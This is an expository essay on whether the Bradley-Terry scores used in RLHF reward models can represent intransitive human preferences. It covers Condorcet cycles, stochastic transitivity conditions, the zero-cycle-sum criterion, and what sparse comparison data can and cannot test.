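# Whether a score can represent human preferences that are not transitive

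## Pairwise preferences, scores and three ways to justify a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI system when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a formula for it. People pick the better of two outputs. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives each output one number, and then train the original system to produce outputs with high numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. RLHF has since become a standard stage in training chatbots.

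Giving each output a single score ranks all the outputs from worst to best. But a person, or more easily a group, may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can match all three preferences. How serious this is depends on what the score is for and on what "intransitive" means, since people use the word for several quite different findings.

### Gathering the comparisons

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and incomparable pairs were excluded from the dataset.

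With language models, the item is a written answer to a prompt, and the formats vary. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers, which came from different variants of the model so that they would differ more. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held a conversation and picked one of two replies at every turn; the researchers discarded the cases where a worker was unsure. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because comparisons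 from the same ranking were so strongly correlated, so they treated each ranking as one training example instead.

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even where annotators used a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". This discards how strongly each person felt, so the only remaining indication of strength is how often people choose a over b.

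The basic quantity is the preference probability P(a,b), the probability that a judge chooses a over b. With ties left out or split, P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. P(a,b) can mean the share of a population that would choose a, or the chance that one wavering person chooses a today. Preference data for language models mix the two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment, labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent still disagreed a good deal. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. As a rough guide, if every pair were equally contested, which is surely false, that rate would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair.

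### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that, as Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes, Ernst Zermelo had proposed independently in 1929. Each item a has a score r(a), and

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where one unit of score is about 174 Elo points. Cattelan treats the model as one of a family in which some increasing function, here called the link, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The link is the logistic curve above in Bradley-Terry and the cumulative normal curve in an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

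Solving the formula for the difference of scores gives

log(P(a,b) / P(b,a)) = r(a) − r(b).

The left-hand side is the log odds of a over b. It is zero when the judges split evenly and positive when most choose a.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Writing σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the loss on one comparison is

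−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training lowers its average over the dataset. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. To see where the scores settle, suppose judges compare the same two answers many times and choose a in a share p of cases. With d for r(a) − r(b), the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = p, which is to say where d equals the observed log odds. For two answers this always works, short of unanimity. Three answers have three log odds between them but only two independent differences of scores, and that is where the trouble can start.

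The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI's team used this freedom to shift its reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. Annotators nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added for each prompt, and the comparisons don't determine whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another. They also don't determine the score at which answers go from bad to good. Cattelan observes that two judges can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

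Reward modelling also has much less data per answer than the formula might suggest. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Nobody observes P(a,b) directly for any pair, let alone for all three pairs among three answers, so the network has to interpolate from similar texts. OpenAI's rankings do include all three pairs, but a ranking by one person cannot contain a cycle. People's preferences could easily contain a cycle that neither kind of dataset would show directly.

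### Four things called intransitive

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity first among the Bradley-Terry assumptions, meaning that if judges prefer y1 to y2 and y2 to y3, then they prefer y1 to y3. Whether this is right depends on what "prefer" means.

If intransitivity refers to single answers, it means that a judge picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A. The Bradley-Terry model is compatible with such circles and implies how often they should occur. Take three equally good items and three independent comparisons, each a coin flip. In six of the eight equally likely outcomes, one item wins both its comparisons, which yields an order. In the other two, every item wins once and loses once, so the probability of a circle is 1/4. Differences in quality make circles less common but don't eliminate them. If A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability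 2/3, the model implies that A beats C with probability 4/5, and circles still occur in (2/3)(2/3)(1/5) + (1/3)(1/3)(4/5) = 8/45 of cases, about 18%. Both figures assume independent comparisons. A judge who remembers the last two choices will probably produce fewer circles, so a low count isn't strong evidence for the model.

A majority cycle, by contrast, is a chain of items in which judges choose each item over the next, and the last over the first, more than half the time. The cycle is in the probabilities themselves, so collecting more data only makes it more certain. Weak stochastic transitivity rules out such cycles: if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then so is P(a,c). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no exact ties, any longer majority cycle implies a cycle of three,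 so checking triples is enough.

Psychologists and statisticians also use conditions on the size of the majorities. Under moderate stochastic transitivity, when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are at least 1/2, P(a,c) is at least the smaller of the two. Under strong stochastic transitivity, it is at least the larger. Bradley-Terry implies the strong form, because if r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c), the gap between a and c is at least as large as the gap between a and b or between b and c. A population can violate these conditions even when its majorities rank the options without cycles, so a report of "intransitive preferences" may mean only that one of these conditions failed.

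Finally, the log odds may fail to add up. Since r(a) − r(c) is the sum of r(a) − r(b) and r(b) − r(c), a Bradley-Terry score requires the log odds of a over c to equal the log odds of a over b plus those of b over c. To see how far apart the conditions are, fix P(A,B) at 0.6 and P(B,C) at 0.9 and let only P(A,C) vary:

| P(A,C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Log odds add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | no | no | no | no |
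| 0.55 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.70 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.91 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 27/29 (about 0.931) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last value, odds of 27 to 2, comes from multiplying odds of 3 to 2 by odds of 9 to 1. Any other value, even one that looks orderly, rules out an exact Bradley-Terry score. For more than three items, the same test applies around every closed loop. The assumption in the *Guide*'s list is therefore false for single answers. It is true for majorities, but it is a small part of what the model requires.

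### Condorcet's three annotators

Pooled comparisons can form a majority cycle even when each annotator's preferences are transitive. The standard example, adapted here to annotators, goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B and C from best to worst, one as ABC, another as BCA and the third as CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B (ABC and CAB), two prefer B to C (ABC and BCA), and two prefer C to A (BCA and CAB).

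Developers do pool preferences, though. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among other presumptions, that one model can be trained to represent many users' preferences by aggregating their individual utilities. Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions under which this works. Each answer has a fixed utility that is the same for everyone. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the larger total. If the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) of the same width, the shares of choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

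Condorcet's annotators fit the first part of that account, since each could be giving the answers 2, 1 and 0 points in order. But they violate the independence assumption, because an annotator who puts B first always puts C above A. The derivation rules out cycles by assuming that disagreement is unpatterned noise around a shared utility, and disagreement between groups with different tastes or politics doesn't obviously look like noise. How often real preferences have the pattern a cycle needs is an empirical question that the example alone can't answer.

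### What a justified score could mean

The most demanding sense is representation, which requires the score, put through the link, to reproduce P(a,b) for every pair. Condorcet's example has no such score under Bradley-Terry, because r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to equal log 2, about 0.69, but they sum to zero for any scores. Practitioners often say they are not aiming for representation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic" and treats it as a tractable approximation, to be judged by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour that results. This is sensible, but calibration is itself a test of representation, because a predicted 70% is calibrated only if judges choose that answer about 70% of the time.

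A score can also be justified as an order, meaning that r(a) > r(b) whenever P(a,b) > 1/2. The gaps between scores can be any size. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, a score of this kind exists for a finite set of answers exactly when there is no majority cycle. A cycle rules out such a score because the highest-scoring answer in the cycle would lose to another answer in it. If there is no cycle, some answer beats all the rest. That answer gets the top score, and the same step is repeated on the remaining answers until all have scores. Every row of the table except the first has a score in this sense.

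Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to order answers correctly, since any increasing transformation of the score leaves the best answer unchanged. This is correct for sampling several answers and keeping the top one, but not for the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The optimum of that objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score and τ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. With τ = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, a score gap of 1 leads to a 73:27 mixture and a gap of 2 to 88:12, so the trained system differs even though the order is the same.

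In the remaining sense, decision, a score is justified if maximising it selects an output that one can defend. This can hold even where order fails. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which y1 beats y2 with 51%, y2 beats y3 with 51% and y3 beats y1 with 54%, while y4 beats y1, y2 and y3 with 53%, 52% and 51%. No score agrees with all six majorities, but any score that ranks y4 first selects the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. The cycle among the other three does not affect that choice. With Condorcet's annotators, no answer beats every other. Whichever one the system gives, two of the three annotators prefer a particular alternative, so defending the choice requires a different standard.

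## When a Bradley-Terry score fits pairwise preferences exactly

A score represents pairwise preferences if it reproduces every preference probability. The comparison graph has a point for each item and a line between any two items that judges compared. Suppose every probability on a line is strictly between 0 and 1, and let L(a,b) be the log odds of a over b, so that L(b,a) = −L(a,b). A Bradley-Terry score represents the preferences if it gives each item a a number r(a) such that L(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) on every line. Such a score exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of the graph. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this form of the result for reward models, though versions of it are much older.

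The probabilities must be strictly between 0 and 1 because the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores equals the log odds of the preference, and a unanimous preference would require an infinite difference.

### The proof

Suppose a score r fits the preferences exactly. Around a cycle from a to b to c and back to a, the log odds are r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a). Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log odds sum to zero. The same is true of a cycle of any length.

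Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can build the score by choosing a reference item o and setting r(o) = 0. For any other item a with a route to o in the graph, r(a) is the sum of the log odds of the steps from a to o. For instance, if the route runs from a through b to o, then r(a) = L(a,b) + L(b,o).

Suppose two routes from a to o gave different totals. Going out by one and back by the other would then make a closed walk whose log odds don't sum to zero. If the walk repeats items, we can cut it at those items into simple cycles and back-and-forth steps. The back-and-forth steps cancel, so at least one cycle would have a nonzero sum, which contradicts the assumption. Every route therefore gives the same total. Now take any line between a and b. One way to get from a to o is to step to b first and then follow b's route, so r(a) = L(a,b) + r(b), as the model requires.

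The score is unique up to an added constant in each connected part of the graph. If r and r′ both fit, then r(a) − r(b) = r′(a) − r′(b) for every line joining a and b. So r − r′ is the same at both ends of each line, and therefore throughout the connected part. The constants for separate parts can be chosen independently, so if annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, scores can't be compared across prompts.

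### When checking triples is enough

If judges compared every pair, the test reduces to triples. Fix an item o and set r(a) = L(a,o). For any two other items a and b, the triple condition

L(a,b) + L(b,o) + L(o,a) = 0

rearranges to L(a,b) = r(a) − r(b). This argument uses only the triples that contain o, so even the full list of triples has redundant entries. With ten items there are 120 triples, and checking 36 of them settles the matter.

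When some pairs were never compared, the log odds can fail to sum to zero around a longer cycle even if they do around every triangle. Suppose judges choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each with probability 0.6, and nobody compared A with C or B with D. The comparison graph has no triangles, yet the log odds around the ring sum to 4 × 0.405, or 1.62. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, distinguish local inconsistency, which shows up in triangles, from global inconsistency of this kind. Checking triangles is enough when every cycle is a combination of triangles. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), this holds for any chordal graph, meaning one in which every cycle of four or more items has a line between two items that aren't neighbours in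 the cycle.

Whether the ring is a separate kind of inconsistency depends on what one assumes about the missing pairs. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model* assumes that every pair has a preference probability, even if no one observed it. On that assumption, at least one triple in the ring must have a nonzero sum. L(A,C) enters the sum for A, C, D with a plus sign and the sum for A, B, C with a minus sign, so it cancels when the two sums are added. They total 1.62 whatever the value of L(A,C), so they can't both be zero. If judges compared A with C, their preferences would show which triples are inconsistent.

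### Two probabilities fix the third

For three items, taking exponentials turns the zero sum into a condition on the probabilities themselves:

P(a,b) P(b,c) P(c,a) = P(b,a) P(c,b) P(a,c).

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the name "product rule" to Luce and Suppes. If the three comparisons are independent, the left-hand side of the rule is the probability that single answers form the circle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the right-hand side is the probability that they form the reverse circle. Under Bradley-Terry, the two circles are therefore equally likely.

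The rule leaves no freedom in the third probability. Writing p for P(A,B) and q for P(B,C), a formula that Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) give in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* amounts to

P(A,C) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If p and q are both 0.7, this is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. Hamilton and colleagues report a 1983 argument by Jech that makes the formula intuitive. If nobody can compare A with C directly, A gets a win when A beats B and B beats C, C gets a win when both results are reversed, and other outcomes are left undecided. A then wins 49% of the time and C wins 9%, so A's share of the decided cases is about 0.845. Jech called this the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The result is a reasonable guess about A and C when the only evidence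 comes from comparisons with B, but judges who see A and C side by side need not agree with it.

Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. These preferences satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But the log odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A are 0.85, 0.85 and −1.10, which sum to 0.60, and a Bradley-Terry score requires a sum of zero. If the three choices are independent, they form the circle A over B, B over C, C over A in 12.3% of cases and the reverse circle in 6.8%. If 75% is the true probability for A over C, no Bradley-Terry score reproduces all three probabilities.

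Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when every judge who has a preference ranks the answers the same way. For example, half the judges might read carefully and follow the model exactly, choosing A over B and B over C with probability 0.9, and therefore A over C with probability 81/82. If the other half don't read and pick at random, the pooled probabilities are 0.70 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and 0.744 for A over C, which don't fit the model.

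Xing develops a more general account, in which the log odds on a pair equal the difference in value multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus a default tendency. If attention is the same for all pairs and there is no default, the score only changes scale and the cycle sums stay at zero. If attention varies from pair to pair, they generally don't. The cycle sums can also stay at zero when there is a default. For example, if judges favour concise answers by a fixed amount, a Bradley-Terry score can absorb that as a bonus for each concise answer. The score then fits exactly but still differs from what the judges would value if they had considered everything relevant. Zero cycle sums therefore establish that a score reproduces choices, but not that it measures quality.

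Bradley-Terry can never fit a majority cycle exactly, because the log odds around the cycle are all positive and so can't sum to zero. But the violation may be small. Three majorities of 51% in a cycle give a sum of 0.12, a fifth of the sum for the orderly triple above. The size of the misfit therefore doesn't show whether the majorities cycle.

### Reasons to expect the rule to hold

Although the rule is very restrictive, it can be derived from principles that look reasonable in themselves, and Hamilton and colleagues collect several such derivations. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good started from the idea that if j is more likely to beat k than to beat l, then any other item i should be too. The simplest way to guarantee this is to let odds multiply, so that the odds of i over k are the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k. Good then assumed that the log odds depend only on the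 strengths of the two items. Since log odds add when odds multiply, changing the strength of i shifts the log odds of i over j by the same amount for every j. The log odds are therefore the sum of a term for i and a term for j, and because swapping the items reverses the sign, they are a difference of two scores.

The word "simplest" matters here because scores with a different link also satisfy Good's opening thought but imply a different value for the third probability.

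The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the model in 1959 from a principle about choices among any number of options. His Choice Axiom holds that if people choose i from the full set T with probability p(i), then from a smaller set S they choose it with probability p(i) divided by the sum of p(k) over the options k in S. Removing options rescales the remaining shares in proportion. For a set of just two options this gives

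P(i,j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)),

which is Bradley-Terry with r(i) = log p(i). Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, describe the model as a consequence of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, and note that other researchers have questioned it.

Luce's axiom is a stronger condition than a pairwise score requires. Suppose readers choose among one short answer and two nearly identical long ones, and half prefer short answers while half prefer long ones. Every pair splits 50:50, so equal Bradley-Terry scores fit perfectly. But if readers saw all three at once, half would choose the short answer and about a quarter would choose each long one, whereas the axiom predicts a third for each. Choices can therefore violate the axiom and still fit a pairwise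 score, and a perfect pairwise fit doesn't support the axiom for larger sets. Luce expected complex choices made in several stages to depend on how people grouped the options. Judging two long answers on accuracy and tone seems closer to that case than to a simple choice.

Another derivation of the product rule, published by Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, assumes that the items' win totals contain everything the data can reveal about their strengths. With three items and one comparison per pair, a cycle in either direction gives every item one win. If the totals are sufficient, the relative likelihood of the two cycles can't depend on the strengths. The cycles are equally likely when the strengths are equal, so they must always be equally likely, which is the product rule. An analyst who keeps only win totals loses the evidence about which way the cycles run, which could refute the model.

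The same condition appears in other fields. Strang, Abbott and Thomas call it "arbitrage free" because, if odds were exchange rates, nobody could profit by trading around a cycle. In probability theory, it is Kolmogorov's criterion for whether a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, looks the same when run backwards. Hamilton and colleagues concede that several of their axiomatic derivations of the model may restate one idea. These derivations clarify what a user of the model accepts, but data are needed to show whether human judges satisfy the condition.

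### When preferred and rejected answers are independent

A different kind of justification looks at how the dataset came about. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records themselves, each of which contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Fix a prompt and let D(a,b) be the probability that a record has a as the preferred answer and b as the rejected one. The preference probability is then

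P(a,b) = D(a,b) / (D(a,b) + D(b,a)).

Their factorisation result is that a Bradley-Terry score exists exactly when some positive function h satisfies

D(a,b) / D(b,a) = h(a) / h(b)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The score is log h. Around any cycle the ratios h(a)/h(b) multiply to 1, so this is the cycle criterion written in terms of data frequencies.

Now suppose a developer draws the preferred answer from one distribution p₊ and, independently, the rejected answer from another distribution p₋. Then D(a,b) = p₊(a) p₋(b), and dividing by D(b,a) gives the factorisation with h(a) = p₊(a)/p₋(a). Bradley-Terry holds exactly, with

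r(a) = log(p₊(a) / p₋(a)).

For example, let p₊ give A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let p₋ give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then h is 3 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C. A record shows A preferred to B with probability 0.18 and B preferred to A with probability 0.06, so P(A,B) = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75. The same calculation gives P(B,C) = 0.833 and P(A,C) = 0.9375. The odds are 3 for A over B and 5 for B over C, and their product is 15, the odds for A over C.

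Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can enforce this independence by pairing the output of a "good" generator with the output of a "bad" one. This guarantees an exact score, but no judge compares the outputs. The score measures how much more often the good generator produces a given answer than the bad one does, so the guarantee holds whether or not human preferences are transitive.

Pukdee and colleagues also show a weaker converse. If a Bradley-Terry score r exists, some dataset with independent preferred and rejected answers has the same preference probabilities. They take any distribution μ that gives every answer a positive probability, draw rejected answers from μ, and draw preferred answers from μ reweighted by exp(r). The ratio of the two distributions is then exp(r) up to a constant. But preferred and rejected answers may be dependent in the actual dataset, because D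 also depends on how often each pair is compared, which the preference probabilities don't determine. For example, suppose a prompt has two answers that judges compare only with each other. The preferred answer in each record then determines the rejected one, so the two are completely dependent, yet a Bradley-Terry score exists whenever the judges aren't unanimous.

This limits the use of independence as a diagnostic. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence is a warning sign, as when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. They add that independence may be hard to test in data as high-dimensional as text. Even a clear finding of dependence would not settle whether a score fits exactly. If each original answer appears only with its own edit, the pairs share no answers and form no cycles, so the cycle criterion holds automatically. But if the edited version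 always wins, the data violate the requirement that no probability equal 1.

### What sparse comparisons leave untested

How much a dataset can reveal about the criterion depends on the shape of its comparison graph. Choose just enough lines to hold each connected part together without closing a cycle. There are as many of these as items minus connected parts, and the path construction fits all of them exactly, whatever their log odds. Every additional line closes one new cycle and adds one condition that the data could violate. The number of independent cycles is therefore

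pairs compared − items + connected parts.

| Comparisons | Items | Pairs | Connected parts | Independent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts with two answers each | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Three answers in a chain, A–B–C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Four answers in a ring | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four answers, all pairs | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Nine answers, all pairs | 9 | 36 | 1 | 28 |

The 1,000 prompts, with two answers each, are typical of reward-model data. Their comparisons contain no cycle, so a score's exact fit is not evidence for the Bradley-Terry model. The chain of comparisons between A and B and between B and C has no cycle either, but there the score also makes a prediction. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.7, it predicts that A is preferred to C with probability 0.845, which is untested because A and C were never compared directly.

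OpenAI's largest rankings compared nine answers per prompt. For a Bradley-Terry score to fit every pair of those answers exactly, the preference probabilities must meet 28 conditions. A single annotator's ranking can't test these conditions because it gives only one outcome per pair, so many people would have to judge the same answers. If exactly 70% of judgments favored A over B, 70% favored B over C and 75% favored A over C, the usual normal approximation implies that about 160 comparisons of each pair would be needed to detect the mismatch with Bradley-Terry at the 5% significance level.

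Testing many items at once requires fewer comparisons per pair. Makur and Singh study n items with k comparisons of every pair, and show that the smallest overall departure from Bradley-Terry that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). Quadrupling either n or k therefore halves it, and with enough items, a few comparisons per pair are sufficient. Their analysis requires a connected comparison graph, so it doesn't cover a collection of isolated pairs.

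Leaderboards have enough data to test whether an exact score exists. Xing took votes from Chatbot Arena, dropped ties and kept the pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected part had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent cycles. If an exact score existed, the standard statistic for misfit would average roughly 43, but it was 70.6. When Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, a misfit that large was rare (p = 0.007). A related test on the size of the cyclic part of the log odds gave p = 0.008, but this rose to 0.06 when he counted ties as half a win for each side, and the result lost significance altogether when he also included sparsely compared pairs. This is decent evidence against an exact score for that leaderboard. But the items are whole models and the votes mix many prompts and people, so the result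 doesn't show whether an exact score would fit preferences among several answers to one prompt.

In reward modelling, the assumption constrains preferences through parameters that all prompts share. A reward model computes every score from features of the text. When the score is linear in those features, the model is a logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, a case that Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973. With 1,000 features and 100,000 isolated pairs, the comparison graph has no cycles, but the log odds must still satisfy at least 99,000 linear equations for a linear score to fit exactly.

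Suppose judges prefer a brief answer to a detailed one on the first prompt, a detailed answer to a playful one on the second, and a playful answer to a brief one on the third, each time with probability 2/3. No single prompt contains a cycle, so scoring each answer to each prompt separately would fit all three preferences exactly. A network whose score depends only on style can't do this, for the same reason that no score fits Condorcet's three annotators. If the score can also depend on the prompt, the network may learn that brevity suits the first prompt and playfulness the third, and an exact fit is possible again. A misfit could therefore mean that preferences between styles are cyclic, or only that the best style depends on the prompt and the network's score doesn't reflect this.

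Sun and colleagues argue for also asking people to compare answers to different prompts. The first comparison between two prompts only sets the constant offset between their scores, but further comparisons close cycles and so test the model. However, a comparison between a brief answer to one question and a playful answer to another reflects both style and subject. Judges would have to compare all three styles on the same prompt many times to show whether the styles themselves form a cycle.

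## When a score with any increasing link can represent preferences

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per item is enough and that the logistic curve turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability. Suppose again that judges choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 75% of the time. These preferences violate only the assumption about the curve. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, we can fit all three probabilities exactly by replacing the logistic curve with a link that returns 70% for a lead of 1 and 75% for a lead of 2. This works because we are free to choose the link after seeing the data. Thurstone's cumulative normal curve is fixed in advance and would not fit. From the two 70% majorities, it predicts that judges choose A over C 85.3% of the time, close to Bradley-Terry's 84.5%.

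The link doesn't have to depend on a difference at all. In the general version each item a has a score u(a), and

P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)),

where F rises with the first score and falls with the second. Such a link could, for instance, make a given gap count for more between two excellent answers than between two poor ones.

### No increasing link can represent a majority cycle

Suppose u(a) ≤ u(b). Raising the first score from u(a) to u(b) can't lower F, and lowering the second score from u(b) to u(a) can't lower it either, so

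P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)) ≤ F(u(b), u(b)) ≤ F(u(b), u(a)) = P(b,a).

If u(a) is at most u(b), an increasing link makes P(a,b) at most P(b,a). These two probabilities sum to 1, so P(a,b) is at most 1/2. So whenever P(a,b) is above 1/2, u(a) is greater than u(b). A majority cycle from a to b to c and back to a would require u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible, and the same goes for a cycle of any length.

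The proof holds for any increasing F and for a network of any size that computes u. No increasing link therefore fits the majority preferences of Condorcet's three annotators, even if a developer learns the link from the data together with the scores. The same is true of a cycle of three 51% majorities, because the proof does not depend on the size of the majorities.

Ties can violate weak stochastic transitivity when F is flat in places, which the proof allows because it only requires that F never decrease. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Judges can't perceive a gap of 1, so F is 1/2 for that gap, but it is 0.7 for a gap of 2. Half of the judges then choose C over B, and half choose B over A. Weak stochastic transitivity therefore requires at least half to choose C over A, but only 30% do.

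Peter Fishburn introduced this permissive form in 1973 under the name monotone scalability. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, restates Fishburn's exact condition for such a score to exist on finite and countable sets. The condition, called weak independence, is that if a does better than b against some item c, then a does no worse than b against any other item d (P(a,c) > P(b,c) implies P(a,d) ≥ P(b,d)). Neither weak independence nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. A score with a partly flat link can represent ties that aren't transitive, but never a majority cycle. If F is strictly increasing in the first score and strictly decreasing in the second, only equal scores produce a tie, and weak stochastic transitivity holds in full.

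### A link with no restrictions fits everything

The proof no longer applies if F can be any function, because one number per answer can then reproduce a cycle. Suppose Condorcet's answers A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and F(1,2), F(2,3) and F(3,1) all equal 2/3, with 1/3 for the reversed pairs. The numbers and F together reproduce his cycle exactly.

A score can represent any finite set of preferences if each item gets a different number and F is a lookup table of the preference probabilities. With ten items, the table has 45 free entries, one for each pair, so the model can fit any pattern of choices but can't predict the choice for a pair that judges haven't compared. Requiring F to be smooth doesn't change this, because some smooth function passes through any finite set of points.

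A computer stores each of a language model's answers as a string of bits, which can be read as a single whole number. If that number were the score, a sufficiently complicated F could decode two scores back into two texts and return any preference between them. The score would only identify the answer, so a higher score wouldn't mean a better answer. Together, the score and F would amount to a pair score, a number assigned to two items together.

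Condorcet's table also shows that the trick does not keep F monotonic. When the first item is A, F is 1/2 against the number 1, 2/3 against 2, and 1/3 against 3, so it rises and then falls. Without some restriction like monotonicity, the existence of a score implies nothing about preferences.

### From an order to a distance

Several forms lie between Bradley-Terry and the lookup table, each with an exact condition on the preferences it can represent. The table below lists them from least to most demanding. The conditions apply to a finite set in which every pair has a preference probability, and the last two rows also require that no probability is 0 or 1. F is strictly increasing in the rows where it has a single argument.

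| Form of P(a,b) | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| F((u(a) − u(b)) / s(a,b)), with s(a,b) = s(b,a) any positive number | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b)), with d a distance | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| F(u(a), u(b)), with flat stretches allowed but u matching every majority and tie | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| F(u(a), u(b)), strictly monotone | Strong stochastic transitivity in a strict form |
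| F(u(a) − u(b)) | Acyclicity |
| Bradley-Terry | Log odds sum to zero around every cycle |

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, proves the results in the first two rows. For the weakest form, we can rank the items by majority preference, give higher-ranked items higher scores, and set s(a,b) for each pair to whatever number makes the formula return the right probability. The scores then determine only which item the majority chooses. The size of the majority is stored in s, which has a separate value for every pair, so this is the lookup table again, except that the direction of each preference has to follow an order. For example, the model allows 95% to choose A over B and 95% to choose B over C while just 51% choose A over C.

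Moderate utility, a formula that the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, adds the restriction that the divisor d must be a distance. Going directly from a to c is therefore never longer than going through b: d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). The idea is that people find it harder to compare items that differ more in kind. For any given gap in score, a larger distance moves the probability closer to 1/2.

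To see what the triangle inequality adds, suppose majorities choose a over b and b over c. Then

(u(a) − u(c)) / d(a,c) ≥ [(u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c))] / [d(a,b) + d(b,c)].

The right-hand side is an average of the ratio for a and b and the ratio for b and c, weighted by the distances, so it is at least as large as the smaller ratio. P(a,c) is therefore at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), which is moderate stochastic transitivity. In the example with two majorities of 95%, at least 95% must now choose A over C.

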